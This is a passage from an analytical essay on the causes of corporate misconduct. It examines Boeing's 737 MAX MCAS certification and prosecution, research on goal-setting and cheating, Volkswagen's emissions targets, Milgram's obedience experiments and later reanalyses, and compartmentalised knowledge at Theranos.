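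So the colleague had described the accident accurately but not classified it as a safety problem. On 22 June a review meeting found "no real requirement violation" and called the test pilot's problem an "easy fix". It saw no need to redesign MCAS for a faulty sensor, because other systems would react to the failure and MCAS was "small in comparison". It also decided against more flight tests. Everyone at the meeting was asking whether the aircraft met its requirements, but an aircraft can meet them and still be dangerous.

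These exchanges are the best evidence that the language misled the people who used it. Boeing's staff were writing to one another, not to a regulator, and they sound sincerely reassured. Schedule pressure may have made reassurance welcome. Thiokol's engineers had reasoned about the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way, but they had shown their reasoning to NASA. The FAA could not check Boeing's reasons for accepting repeated activation because, as Boeing later acknowledged, those reasons were in an email summary of the meeting and not in its formal certification records.

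### Did Boeing follow the rules?

Boeing's defence is that each step followed accepted certification practice. In September 2020 one of its lawyers told the House Committee that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to regulators and customers and had explicitly called it new. The company also said it had told the FAA several times about the wider range of speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the redesigned software in flight tests. No specific rule required Boeing to report its engineers' concerns or the ten-second result. Calling MCAS part of Speed Trim was technically correct. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had certified the software and found gaps in the information it had received, but no "noncompliances".

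Much of this is true, and the Democrats' account concedes that Boeing did not hide MCAS from the FAA. But according to the international panel, Boeing never updated the certification plans, where FAA engineers would have expected to find the change. The FAA's review was a draft that it never finished, and the agency was partly judging its own work. By November 2016 it had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, so Boeing employees often decided whether Boeing's own descriptions were acceptable. The 2013 minutes weaken the defence further, because if staff chose a description partly to avoid closer scrutiny, it proves little that the aircraft passed the lighter scrutiny.

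The defence is stronger against the charge that engineers knowingly gambled with passengers' lives. A crash was always going to cost Boeing far more than simulator training, and nobody in the June 2016 emails seems to expect one. The House Committee called it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and withheld its test data from the FAA through deception or poor judgment. The answer probably differs from person to person. The staff who wrote the 2013 plan were trying to influence regulators, but the engineers writing in June 2016 had mostly convinced themselves that MCAS was safe.

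Boeing's conduct after the first crash could reflect either a sincere belief that pilots did not need to know about MCAS or worry about lawsuits. Its first bulletin to pilots, on 6 November 2018, did not mention MCAS, and the company described the software to airlines four days later, after they asked for more information. In January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of training manuals were still valid. A senior Boeing engineer told Congress only in October 2019, after the second crash, that pilots wanted more information and that the company would put it in the manuals.

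### The criminal case

The charge against Boeing covered much less than this history. The company's 2021 admission concerned pilot training, not the single sensor or the decisions of June 2016. But the training issue may have been decisive. According to Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Judge Reed O'Connor accepted that the people killed were victims of the crime, reasoning that an honest account would have led to training that prevented the crashes. O'Connor said in 2023 that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history".

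The 2021 agreement came within two days of expiring without a prosecution. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which helped to persuade the Department of Justice that Boeing had broken the terms. After O'Connor had rejected the resulting plea deal and Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists what Boeing agreed to pay instead. It would pay a fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and put another $444.5 million into a fund for the families. The fund was to be shared equally among the victims, which comes to

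$444.5 million / 346 ≈ $1.28 million

for each person who died.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". According to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*, he called the families' objections compelling but held that a judge could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The families also complained that prosecutors had made the 2021 agreement without consulting them, which O'Connor had found in 2022 broke the law on victims' rights. Cassell complains that the appeals court called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 deal, WTOP News reported.

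In March 2026 the appeals court held that the law on victims' rights does not give victims an unlimited right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case. Two months later it declined to rehear the case because it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal, as Curley reported.

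## Impossible targets and fear of speaking

Volkswagen planned to sell diesels in the United States before it had an engine that could meet the new emissions limits. Boeing was marketing the MAX to airlines in 2014 as a "[n]o simulator required" aircraft, years before the FAA decided what training pilots needed, according to a letter to colleagues from DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation. In both companies, engineers had to deliver something that others had already promised. Some management scholars think hard targets like these can push ordinary staff into misconduct they would never have sought out.

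### How a target leads to a shortcut

Hundreds of experiments have found that people perform better when given a specific, difficult target than when told to do their best. A target focuses attention and makes people uncomfortable with falling short. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argue in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that these effects also cause harm.

People who focus on a target overlook other things. Ordóñez and colleagues cite an experiment by Staw and Boettger (1990) in which students proofread a paragraph with grammar and content errors. Those told to correct one kind of error were less likely to fix both than those told to do their best. In a study by Gilliland and Landis (1992), people with difficult targets for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality, perhaps because quantity is easier to measure.

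Admitting failure also becomes harder. *Goal Missed, Self Hit* argues that people who miss a high, specific target tend to conclude that they lack ability, which damages their self-image even if nobody punishes them.

Finally, each added requirement rules out some honest solutions. Volkswagen's engine had to appeal to American buyers and stay below the nitrogen oxide limit, and Audi's larger engine had to do both without a bigger AdBlue tank taking up boot space. If no honest design meets every requirement, somebody has to give one up, and it is tempting to drop the one that is hardest to check. Here that was the nitrogen oxide limit, because customers would notice a small boot but nobody can see nitrogen oxides.

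However, if the target is open to discussion, a company can delay the product, cancel it or sell fewer units instead of taking the shortcut. Whether engineers feel able to propose these alternatives depends on how their superiors treat bad news.

### Nine words in a minute

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether targets make people lie about their results. They gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle that involved making words from seven letters. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached. A third group had the same target and could earn $2 for each round they met it.

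The students then marked their own work and ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. Those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. The students had every reason to think nobody could check their claims, but an extra round had given each of them a unique set of letters, so the experimenters could match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

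In the do-your-best group, 10.5 percent of students claimed at least one round they had not earned, compared with 22.7 percent of those given a target without payment and 30.2 percent of those paid for reaching their target. Careless marking cannot explain this, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and students with targets mostly erred in their own favour.

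The percentages represent only 6, 10 and 16 people, and the result for the unpaid target is fragile. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction, and on that basis the gap between the unpaid target and no target just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.048). The more common two-sided test would roughly double that figure and put it outside. The result for the paid target is sturdier. Even there, some students would probably have cheated without a target. If the do-your-best group is a guide, they made up

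10.5 / 30.2 ≈ 0.35,

or about a third of the cheats.

Students lied most when they were one word short of nine. In those rounds, students told to do their best falsely claimed a ninth word 4 times out of 27, those with an unpaid target 10 times out of 29, and those with a paid target 16 times out of 33. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

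Anyone in the paid group could have emptied the envelope, but only one person took a dollar without a false claim to cover it. The students apparently needed the false claim, which is closer to moral disengagement than to pure amoral calculation, because an amoral calculator would have taken the money without one.

### The quarrel over "Goals Gone Wild"

*Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez and colleagues, combined this experiment with examples from business. In the early 1990s, Sears set its car-repair staff a quota of $147 of sales an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker Miniscribe shipped bricks to customers to meet shipping targets. Ford's Lee Iacocca wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done. The paper compared targets to a prescription drug that needs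 careful dosing and a warning label.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose research had done the most to establish the benefits of targets, replied in the same journal. In their title, they asked whether the "attackers" of goal setting had "abandoned good scholarship", according to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*. They mainly objected that the case against goal setting rested largely on anecdotes. Their opponents quote them as writing of the word-puzzle experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers of the dangers.

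In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded that the finding was not typical. They thought this was because goal-setting researchers had rarely given participants a chance to cheat. In *Science and Ethics*, Latham and Locke (2009) then discussed what should count as evidence against targets.

Locke and Latham were right that the anecdotes are weak evidence. The Pinto has been used as an example of ethical fading, cold calculation and a target gone wrong, so it can hardly be strong evidence for any of them. But their opponents had the stronger argument about experiments, because a study in which nobody can cheat can't show how often targets lead to cheating.

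Researchers have since run more of the experiments that Ordóñez and colleagues asked for. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated to disengage*, argued from three studies in workplaces and laboratories that high targets lead to misconduct partly because people start to excuse it. Niven and Healy (2016), in *Susceptibility to the 'Dark Side' of Goal-Setting*, proposed that the effect depends on how readily a person justifies wrongdoing. According to *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, targets for results encourage misconduct because people want to avoid failing, and harder targets encourage it more, but targets for learning do not have this effect.

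Other results are less clear. *Managing in the new normal* reports an experiment in which the way goals were set made no difference to how much people lied, though they lied more in the second work session than in the first. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty* pooled 33 studies with 19,787 participants. Students who cared about proving their ability were somewhat more dishonest in studies that measured behaviour or intentions, but not in studies that used students' own reports of cheating.

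Evidence from workplaces is thinner. The University of Georgia's *High-pressure expectations lead to unethical behavior* describes surveys in which employees reported the pressure they were under and, about a month later, their cheating. The delay helps show which came first, although the same people reported both.

Hard performance targets probably make some people more willing to cheat, at least where they expect nobody to check. We still don't know how large the effect is in companies, where colleagues review the work and a lie can lead to prison. Schweitzer and colleagues themselves said that targets might not increase misconduct much where other people can see what an employee has done.

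### Why people don't pass on bad news

Many employees who know that a target is out of reach don't tell their boss. *The German Ethical Culture Scale (GECS)*, which introduces a questionnaire for measuring a company's ethical culture, reviews research on such silence. Across several studies, a substantial number of respondents said they had kept quiet because they feared personal, social or material consequences. Employees who felt that their organization expected obedience were less willing to report violations or pass bad news to management. Researchers have also found less unethical behaviour where employees could raise concerns.

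These are mostly associations, and misconduct may cause fear as well as result from it, because managers who already have something to hide have a reason to discourage questions.

In an experiment reported in *Under Pressure to Achieve?*, students cheated least when their instructions emphasized learning and gave them some freedom. They cheated more if the learning instructions were controlling, or if they were told to concentrate on their performance, however those instructions were worded. A boss's considerate manner may therefore not be enough to offset a target that rewards only results.

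People also stay silent because they have already objected without success. Fear and resignation look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. A promise not to retaliate might help a frightened engineer, but it would do little for one whose department head has already overruled their objection.

### Volkswagen's targets

Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* mentions Volkswagen in passing as a company where cheating became the norm because staff could not reasonably reach their targets. Critics often point to the company's plan to become the world's largest carmaker by 2018, which required a steep rise in American sales. But that plan dates from after Martin Winterkorn became chief executive in January 2007, and the order to continue with the defeat device came earlier, in November 2006. The plan therefore cannot explain how the project began, though it may help to explain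 why nobody stopped it later.

The pressure in 2006 came from the conflict between what American buyers wanted and what the new limits allowed. The case fits the account of conflicting requirements well but the near-miss result badly, because claiming a ninth word is a small lie and Volkswagen's was enormous.

The company's management style may also have mattered. Ferdinand Piëch, chief executive until 2002 and then chairman of the supervisory board until 2015, had a reputation for ruling by fear. Bob Lutz, a former senior executive at Chrysler and General Motors, wrote in 2015 that he had once complimented Piëch on the narrow gaps between a Golf's body panels. By Lutz's account, Piëch said he had given his engineers six weeks to achieve them and threatened to replace them all if they failed.

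This is a competitor's memory of a conversation some twenty years earlier, and it concerns bodywork. If it is accurate, the threat worked because the engineers could meet the demand honestly. The same threat would have been much more dangerous in an engine laboratory facing a demand that nobody could meet honestly.

Volkswagen's admissions only partly support the idea that fear kept people quiet. Engineers objected to the cheating more than once within their department, but the admissions do not show whether anyone dared to tell the company's top management that the American diesel could not be both clean and popular.

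### Boeing's promise and its survey

Good Morning America reported that House investigators described "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus, whose A320neo had become the fuel-efficient alternative to the 737. Managers of the MAX programme put up a countdown clock to remind staff of the schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressures among the reasons Boeing missed chances to make the aircraft safer.

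Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of $1 million on each MAX if pilots needed simulator training. This made a favorable FAA decision on training a commercial target, and Boeing's technical pilots dealt with the FAA group that would make that decision. A full description of the stronger MCAS would have made a simulator requirement more likely. That gives the pilots a motive, but it does not prove what either of them intended, and the jury that acquitted Forkner heard the government's case about motive.

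In November 2016, the same month the two pilots discussed MCAS in their chat, Boeing surveyed staff who approved safety features on the FAA's behalf about undue pressure. DeFazio and Larsen report that 39 percent of respondents had perceived such pressure and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents cited workload and schedule as major causes, according to Business Insider. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered staff on a range of airliners, not only the MAX. An individual gave the survey to Congress outside Boeing's formal handover of documents. Two senior Boeing officials dismissed the concerns in interviews with the committee's staff, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported.

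According to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, 44 percent of the safety engineers Boeing surveyed in 2019 reported undue pressure and 37 percent feared retaliation. By 2022 those figures had fallen to just under 14 percent and about 24 percent. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that around 20 percent of employees at any large multinational report fear of retaliation.

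By that benchmark the 29 percent in 2016 was high but not extraordinary, so fear alone does not distinguish Boeing from companies whose aircraft or products did not kill anyone. It may still have mattered more at Boeing, because these engineers were acting on the regulator's behalf. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called even the 2022 result "terrible" and said that nobody should fear retaliation. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* describes a survey that reached Congress, in which FAA staff who oversaw manufacturers also said they risked retribution from their bosses if they raised too many safety concerns.

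Fear does not explain the June 2016 emails well, though, because the engineers who asked about MCAS's risks seem to have been reassured rather than silenced.

### What pressure leaves unexplained

Most companies that set hard targets do not end up in court. Even in the word puzzle, where lying paid and looked safe, about 70 percent of students with a paid target never made a false claim in any round. A target can therefore be only part of the cause. Ordóñez and colleagues list lax oversight, financial incentives and a weak commitment to ethics as conditions that make cheating more likely. Nobody can say how much of a fraud to attribute to the target without comparing firms that set equally hard targets but differed in these conditions.

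The account is least convincing for senior people. The head of engine development who let Volkswagen's project continue in 2006 was senior enough to tell the board that the engine was not ready. Heads of department also have superiors and may have more to lose than a young developer, so fear could have played some part. But there is no threat in the company's admissions that would explain his order, although they contain little about the Management Board.

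Senior people also have a reason to blame the target. When Sears settled with the authorities, its chairman, Edward Brennan, said that the "goal setting process for service advisers created an environment where mistakes did occur". In that statement he did not say who set the quota, and he described a company-wide practice of overcharging customers as "mistakes".

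## Obedience to authority or belief in the cause

Targets and fear put pressure on people who have something to lose. But in the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would keep giving a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, even though they could have refused without being penalized. Psychologists still disagree about whether his participants gave in to authority or believed in the research they were helping with.

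### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men, including postal clerks, salesmen and engineers, for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each received $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and a mild-mannered accountant who worked for Milgram the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. He told the teacher to test the learner on pairs of words and press a switch to shock him for each wrong answer, moving up one switch every time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner received no shocks, but nearly all the teachers believed he did.

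At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four "prods" in a fixed order:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused, the experimenter ended the session.

Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and none expected more than 3 people in 100 to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 did. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they went on.

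No teacher stopped before the learner first pounded, at 300 volts. Five men refused to go further, and four more stopped after the 315-volt shock, when he pounded again, so nine of the 14 refusals came when he protested. In later versions the teacher could usually hear the learner's voice, and at 150 volts the learner first demanded to be let out, Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience*. Dominic Packer's analysis of eight versions found that teachers tended to stop when the protests became vocal. In a pilot in which the learner made no sound, almost every teacher went to 450 volts, according to Scientific American.

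The voltage rose by the same amount each time, but people did not drop out at a steady rate, which complicates the idea that small steps alone carry people along. They stopped when the person they were hurting objected. Few of the people a corporate fraud harms are near enough for an engineer to hear them object.

### What changed the result

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results of the 21 in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 323 (43.6 percent) gave it, well below the 65 percent for which the experiment is famous. The table shows some of the versions.

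| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Participant hears the learner's voice from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
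| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so small differences between rows mean little, but large ones are informative. Only one person in 40 chose the maximum shock when free to choose the level, so a hidden wish to hurt people cannot explain the other results. The strongest influence in the combined analysis was whether the experimenter told participants to raise the shock.

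The version in which someone else pressed the switch is the closest to corporate work. An engineer who prepares test data for a colleague's misleading report is in much the same position as the participant who read out the words. This version had the highest obedience rate of any, but none of the ten textbooks that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry examined mentioned it.

In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, assuming that most people who got past that point would have continued. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that his obedience rates were close to Milgram's. However, participants who saw another person refuse obeyed as often as those who did not. That seems to contradict Milgram's result with rebelling peers, but Milgram's participants saw two people refuse, and a single refusal is easier to dismiss as one person's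 oddity. The shortened procedure also left out the part in which the learner became desperate. Elms, who had worked on the original experiments, objected in *Obedience Lite* (2009) that Burger had removed much of the stress that made Milgram's findings relevant to real cases.

### The agentic state

According to McGill University, Milgram at first suspected that his obedient participants had chosen to cooperate, but he later came to think that they had submitted. He proposed that people can act autonomously or enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out an authority's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for the result. This would explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. It would also explain why only 4 of 20 participants went to the end when one experimenter told them to continue and another told them to stop, because they no longer had a single authority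 to submit to.

But the obedient participants weren't passive. PsyPost describes a study of 117 recordings in which both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist the experimenter, though in different ways. When Milgram asked participants to divide the responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the agentic state against this evidence by pointing out that participants gave these answers afterwards, when they may already have been blaming themselves.

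The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has also revived Milgram's explanation. According to Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, she interviewed people who took part in mass killings in Cambodia and Rwanda, and they often said they had followed orders. Participants in her shock experiments often said the same. The interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because killers have a reason to blame their superiors. The experiments are better evidence, because their participants had much less to excuse.

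### Engaged followership

In *Questioning authority* (2016), the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people who do harm under an authority are engaged followers. They identify with a group and are committed to its cause, which they believe is noble and worthwhile. On this view, Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they wanted to help science and trusted the experimenter to know what it required.

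One well-known piece of evidence against the obedience explanation is how participants in Milgram-style experiments responded to the experimenter's prods to continue. In Burger's replications, 64 percent of participants continued after the first prod, 46 percent after the second and 10 percent after the third. Nobody continued after the fourth, the only one that is clearly an order. One of Milgram's own participants responded to that prod by saying, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America."

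However, the fourth prod always came last, so only people who had already resisted three times heard it. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the order, Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), asked 100 online volunteers to choose an insulting word for each of 30 pictures of groups, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family out walking. Each volunteer was assigned one of Milgram's four prods, saw it after every picture, and could then continue or stop.

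Participants who read that the experiment required them to continue got furthest, to picture 26.9 on average, while those who read that they had no choice got the least far, to 19.5. Participants also said they identified strongly with the study's scientific goals, but not with the researchers.

The results are better evidence that an appeal to science works than that orders fail. Sixteen of the 25 people who saw the appeal to science finished all 30 pictures, compared with 11 who saw the order and 6 who saw "Please continue". The order did better than the polite request on this measure, although the gap could be due to chance. Nobody was hurt in the study, and its participants probably cared about science from the start, since they had volunteered for psychological research without payment.

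Yale's archive of Milgram's papers offers more direct evidence. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues examine participants' reactions to the experiments and argue that the most striking feature was happiness at having helped. This fits the theory, but Milgram's staff had already told participants that the learner was unharmed, and people who have just given what they thought were severe shocks have a reason to value the research they were taking part in.

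In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged several versions of Milgram's experiment and found that people who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Four later studies in *Engaged followership and toxic science* suggest that people's willingness to follow harmful instructions depends partly on the cause they think they are advancing.

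### Objections to engaged followership

Grzyb and Dolinski think the evidence for engaged followership is very weak. They cite an experiment in which the researchers presented the memory study as a commercial marketing test. Participants obeyed as readily as they did when they thought it was science. A defender could reply that people can also identify with a company's project, or with being a good participant. But if identifying with any project counts, it is hard to say what result would contradict the theory.

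They also explain the failure of the fourth prod differently. Participants had been promised that they could leave at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the agreement. This explanation works well for recent experiments, where researchers have to make that promise, but it is weaker for the 1963 experiment, because the promise Milgram reported was only about the money.

Another explanation is that participants feared a confrontation. Milgram noted that they worried about seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they refused the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski report that on average 11 percent of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without confronting the experimenter, and 55 percent in versions where they could not. The versions also differed in other ways, so embarrassment need not account for the whole gap. But Kaposi, in *'Please continue'*,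 also finds that the experimenter's politeness kept participants going, and that they quit once they thought he was being rude. A similar reluctance may help explain why Thiokol's engineers stayed silent when NASA asked for objections to launching *Challenger*.

### What the participants believed

Both explanations assume that the teachers thought they were hurting someone. The psychologist Gina Perry, a co-author of *Meta-Milgram*, disputes this. Brannigan reports that she spent four years on the Yale archive and listened to 140 recordings. In her book *Behind the Shock Machine*, she accuses Milgram of manipulating his results and misleading the public, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Psych, Lies, and Audiotape*. In the recordings, the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, putting more pressure on some participants than Milgram's published account suggests.

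Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared the strength of the shocks people gave with how firmly they believed the shocks were real, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry and three colleagues published it in 2019 in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Perry and her colleagues conclude that many of the obedient participants went on because they did not quite believe the shocks were real.

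Other psychologists read the data differently, reporting in Scientific American that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed the shocks were real. Participants in the 1963 experiment rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. People who did not believe in the shocks would also have had little reason to tremble, and someone who had gone to 450 volts would have a motive to claim afterwards that they had suspected a trick.

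Participants could believe that the shocks were painful without believing that they did serious harm, since the experimenter told them that the shocks could be painful but caused "no permanent tissue damage". PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes a separate study of 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions. It found that most obedient participants justified continuing by saying that the learner was not really being harmed. If that is what they thought at the time, many of them were relying on an expert's assurance. Boeing's engineers did something similar in June 2016, when they accepted at a review meeting that other systems would deal with a faulty sensor.

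### The tapes in 2026

David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analyzed 136 recordings of Milgram's experiments to see whether obedient participants had been running the memory test at all, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants did all of this throughout. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 percent of the shocks they gave, compared with 30.6 percent among those who eventually quit. Their most common fault was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, when he could not have heard it.

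This fits poorly with engaged followership, because someone who went on for the sake of science should have cared whether the learner could hear the questions. It also fits poorly with simple obedience, because these participants often neglected the experimenter's other instructions and reliably followed only the one about the switch. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence about the broken rules helped trap people in a situation that no longer made sense.

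Part of the gap between the two groups may come from timing, because violations became much more common once the learner protested loudly, and the people who quit missed many of those later shocks. The tapes also can't show why participants broke the rules. A frightened person who believes in science might rush through the questions to get to the end.

In their own experiment, run in Poland with Burger's shortened procedure, Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible participants felt. Half of the 80 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables, while the others only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go to 150 volts, compared with four of the other 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experimenter had to prod the teaching group significantly more often, which suggests that some contact with the victim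 makes people more reluctant without necessarily making them stop.

### What each account predicts at work

If Milgram was right, employees will carry out a legitimate superior's instructions largely regardless of their purpose. They are likely to wait for orders, feel that the superior is responsible, and comply less when the superior is absent or when two superiors disagree. If Haslam and Reicher are right, employees who believe in the company's mission need few orders. They will work out for themselves how to advance it, and a blunt command may put them off. They are likely to resist when they stop believing in the mission, decide that their leaders have betrayed it, or identify more strongly with another group, such as their profession or the public.

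The Volkswagen case partly fits both explanations. The order of November 2006 kept the project going despite the engineers' objections, as Milgram would have expected. But engineers later worked out for themselves how to make the cheating more reliable. Orders alone rarely produce that sort of ingenuity, though professional pride might, even in engineers who don't believe in the company's cause.

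At Thiokol, Jerry Mason's remark to Robert Lund about changing hats was more a request to identify with a different group than an order, so engaged followership explains it better than the agentic state does. Engaged followership is also consistent with the pooled studies that linked misconduct on an employer's behalf to identification with the organization.

### An hour in a laboratory

Milgram listed features of his experiment that made obedience likely, and several of them don't apply to a job. His participants had minutes to react to an unfamiliar situation, with nobody to consult. Volkswagen's engineers had years and could consult colleagues, some of whom objected. If people obeyed mainly because they lacked time and advice, employees should resist far more often than Milgram's participants did.

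Other differences suggest that engineers may obey more readily than Milgram's participants did. Those participants would have lost nothing by refusing, whereas an engineer may lose a promotion or a job. Orders may therefore be more effective at work than the fourth prod was in the laboratory, because a department head who says "you have no choice" can often make it nearly true. In most versions of the experiment, participants could also hear the learner, whereas Volkswagen's engineers could not hear the people who breathed the exhaust.

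Spending a long time in an organization may also change how people respond to orders. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 comparison of civilians and military personnel, civilians rated pain higher when they obeyed an order about giving a shock than when they disobeyed one, while military participants showed no reliable difference. The effect was small, and people who join the armed forces may already differ from civilians before they receive any orders.

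A laboratory experiment also can't reproduce how a company's workforce is selected. Milgram recruited strangers through an advertisement, and they left after one session. Employees choose a company partly for its mission, and the company chooses them. Those who lose faith can resign, so the staff who remain after several years may, on average, believe in the mission more than the original group did, even if nobody's belief has grown stronger.

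## Secrecy and divided knowledge in the Theranos laboratory

Theranos staff could easily believe in the company's cause, because cheap tests from a drop of blood would have helped many people. But most of them saw too little of the company to tell whether it could deliver such tests. Companies often protect trade secrets through compartmentalization, which means giving each group only the information it needs for its own task. If the leaders are lying, though, compartmentalization also allows each employee to do a defensible piece of work that helps to deceive outsiders.

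Federal prosecutors Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar (2023) describe in detail who knew what in *Brief for the United States as Appellee*. They were opposing Holmes's appeal, so they chose what to stress, but they cite testimony and exhibits for their statements. Daniel Edlin, a former employee, knew that the military had only evaluated a few devices and had never treated a soldier with one. Han Spivey, the corporate controller, knew that Theranos had earned nothing in 2012 and 2013. Neither needed to know that Holmes was telling investors that the army used the device on the battlefield, or that she told one fund Theranos had earned more than $200 million from the military and drug companies. Balwani told the Securities and Exchange Commission that he didn't think anyone else at Theranos had worked on his financial model. Holmes admitted that "ultimately all roads" led to her, according to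 the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

Much of this division was probably unintended, like Vaughan's structural secrecy, since every company separates its accountants from its chemists. But some of it was deliberate. According to the prosecutors, Holmes had regulators follow a route through the laboratory in 2013 that passed only other manufacturers' machines. Important visitors saw only a Theranos device.

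Divided knowledge can't excuse everyone, however. In June 2014 *Fortune* printed Holmes's claim that Theranos did not buy analyzers from other companies. Anyone who worked beside the laboratory's Siemens machines and read the article could have known this was false.

### Running the Edison

From autumn 2013, patients at some Walgreens pharmacies had blood drawn from a fingertip into a tiny tube. Laboratory associates tested it on an Edison or a modified commercial machine. Balwani described their work as scanning barcodes, loading samples into cartridges and machines, and hitting start. An associate could do all of that correctly without knowing whether the result was right.

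The quality-control checks were the associates' best clue. Erika Cheung put the failure rate at about one in four, and the laboratory's practice was to keep a device that had failed away from patients' samples. That sounds safe, but it offers little protection when failures are so common. Suppose that every device fails a quarter of its checks purely by chance. An associate who tries up to three devices will find one that passes with probability

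1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98,

and that device will be no better than the ones that failed. Real failures were not purely random, but Cheung made much the same point when she testified that changing the device did not remove whatever was causing them. Staff also broke the rule. Kingshuk Das, the last laboratory director, found several instances in 2014 and 2015 in which Theranos had reported patients' results after a device had failed its checks.

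There is no sign that these failures became rarer over time. Cheung worked on the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014. Inspectors later found that 29 percent of the checks in October 2014 had fallen outside Theranos's own acceptable range, Fortune (2016) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In February 2015 a test related to testosterone failed 87 percent of the time, according to BioSpace's *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*. These figures cover different mixes of tests, so they don't prove that the device was getting worse. But an associate had to stay for a year, or see other people's logs, to notice that it wasn't getting better, so a new employee could reasonably have thought the failures were temporary early problems.

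Laboratories often require results to fall within two standard deviations of the expected value, and Theranos used that limit when it reviewed its data in 2016. A properly working machine would produce results outside that range about 5 percent of the time. If Theranos used the same range in 2014, the Edison was failing about six times as often as it should have.

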